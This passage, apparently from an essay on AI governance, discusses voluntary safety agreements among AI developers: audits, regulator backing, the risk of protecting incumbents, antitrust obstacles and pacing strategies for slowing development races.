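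The audits could still become useful for pacing, because an auditor that already has access to a company's controls could also check how capable its unreleased models are and how fast they are improving. Under the accord, however, the reports go to the company's own board. Rivals learn nothing from them, so the audits do not shorten the delay that matters in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

The accord may also be missing the backing of a regulator. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, and one likely reason is its agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties. So far, the accord is more like the chemical industry's programme.

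### Protection for incumbents and antitrust law

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep others out. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect existing firms and their profits. Horowitz's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he is not neutral, but the economics supports the concern. In the raffle example above, five developers that race just break even. If they agreed to halve their research spending, each would expect a profit of $72 billion, even if the agreement did nothing for safety.

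An agreement could also do lasting damage. It might require audits that only large companies can afford, or ban the open-weight models that give customers a cheaper choice. Once the leading companies were earning more because of these rules, they would have the money and the motive to keep them in place after the danger had passed.

An agreement that raises developers' profits isn't necessarily harmful, because one that really reduced risk would also save them money on racing. Askell and colleagues compare the problem to pollution. The law is right to protect price wars, which hurt companies but help their customers. When competition leads companies to pollute more, however, it hurts people who never buy their products, so limiting that kind of competition can benefit the public. Developers could agree on safety and still compete on price, service and everything else.

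Whether an agreement favors the leader depends on how it treats companies that are behind. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes a pacing strategy in which the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits or keeps pace with safety research. That would help challengers and put the leader at a disadvantage. A rule that froze every company at its present level would protect the leader instead. Limits that applied only to the largest training runs, with the same terms for newcomers and a fixed end date, would answer part of the critics' objection, but they would also make the agreement less attractive to the leaders who have to sign it.

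Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and an agreement to develop products more slowly looks very much like an agreement to do that. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. AI developers would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a safer one, but good intentions may not be enough. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an American engineering society's defence that price competition would endanger the public.

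The White House accord probably raises few antitrust problems, because it asks each company to control its own systems. A private agreement on the speed of development would be much riskier, and a president's informal approval would not make it legal. The simplest solution is a law that sets the pace, since a company that obeys a legal limit is not making a deal with its rivals. Congress could also exempt such agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor certain voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. An American exemption would not bind European regulators, and neither it nor an American law would slow down a Chinese developer.

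A developer can also pause without any agreement and hope that its rivals notice and follow, which is how pacing works in Fudenberg and Koh's models. American law generally allows this. But a company that does this needs to know what its rivals are doing, and competitors can break antitrust law just by exchanging details of their unreleased products. Companies could reduce that risk by reporting to an independent evaluator that published only whether each one was keeping to a stated pace, though they would still want legal advice first.
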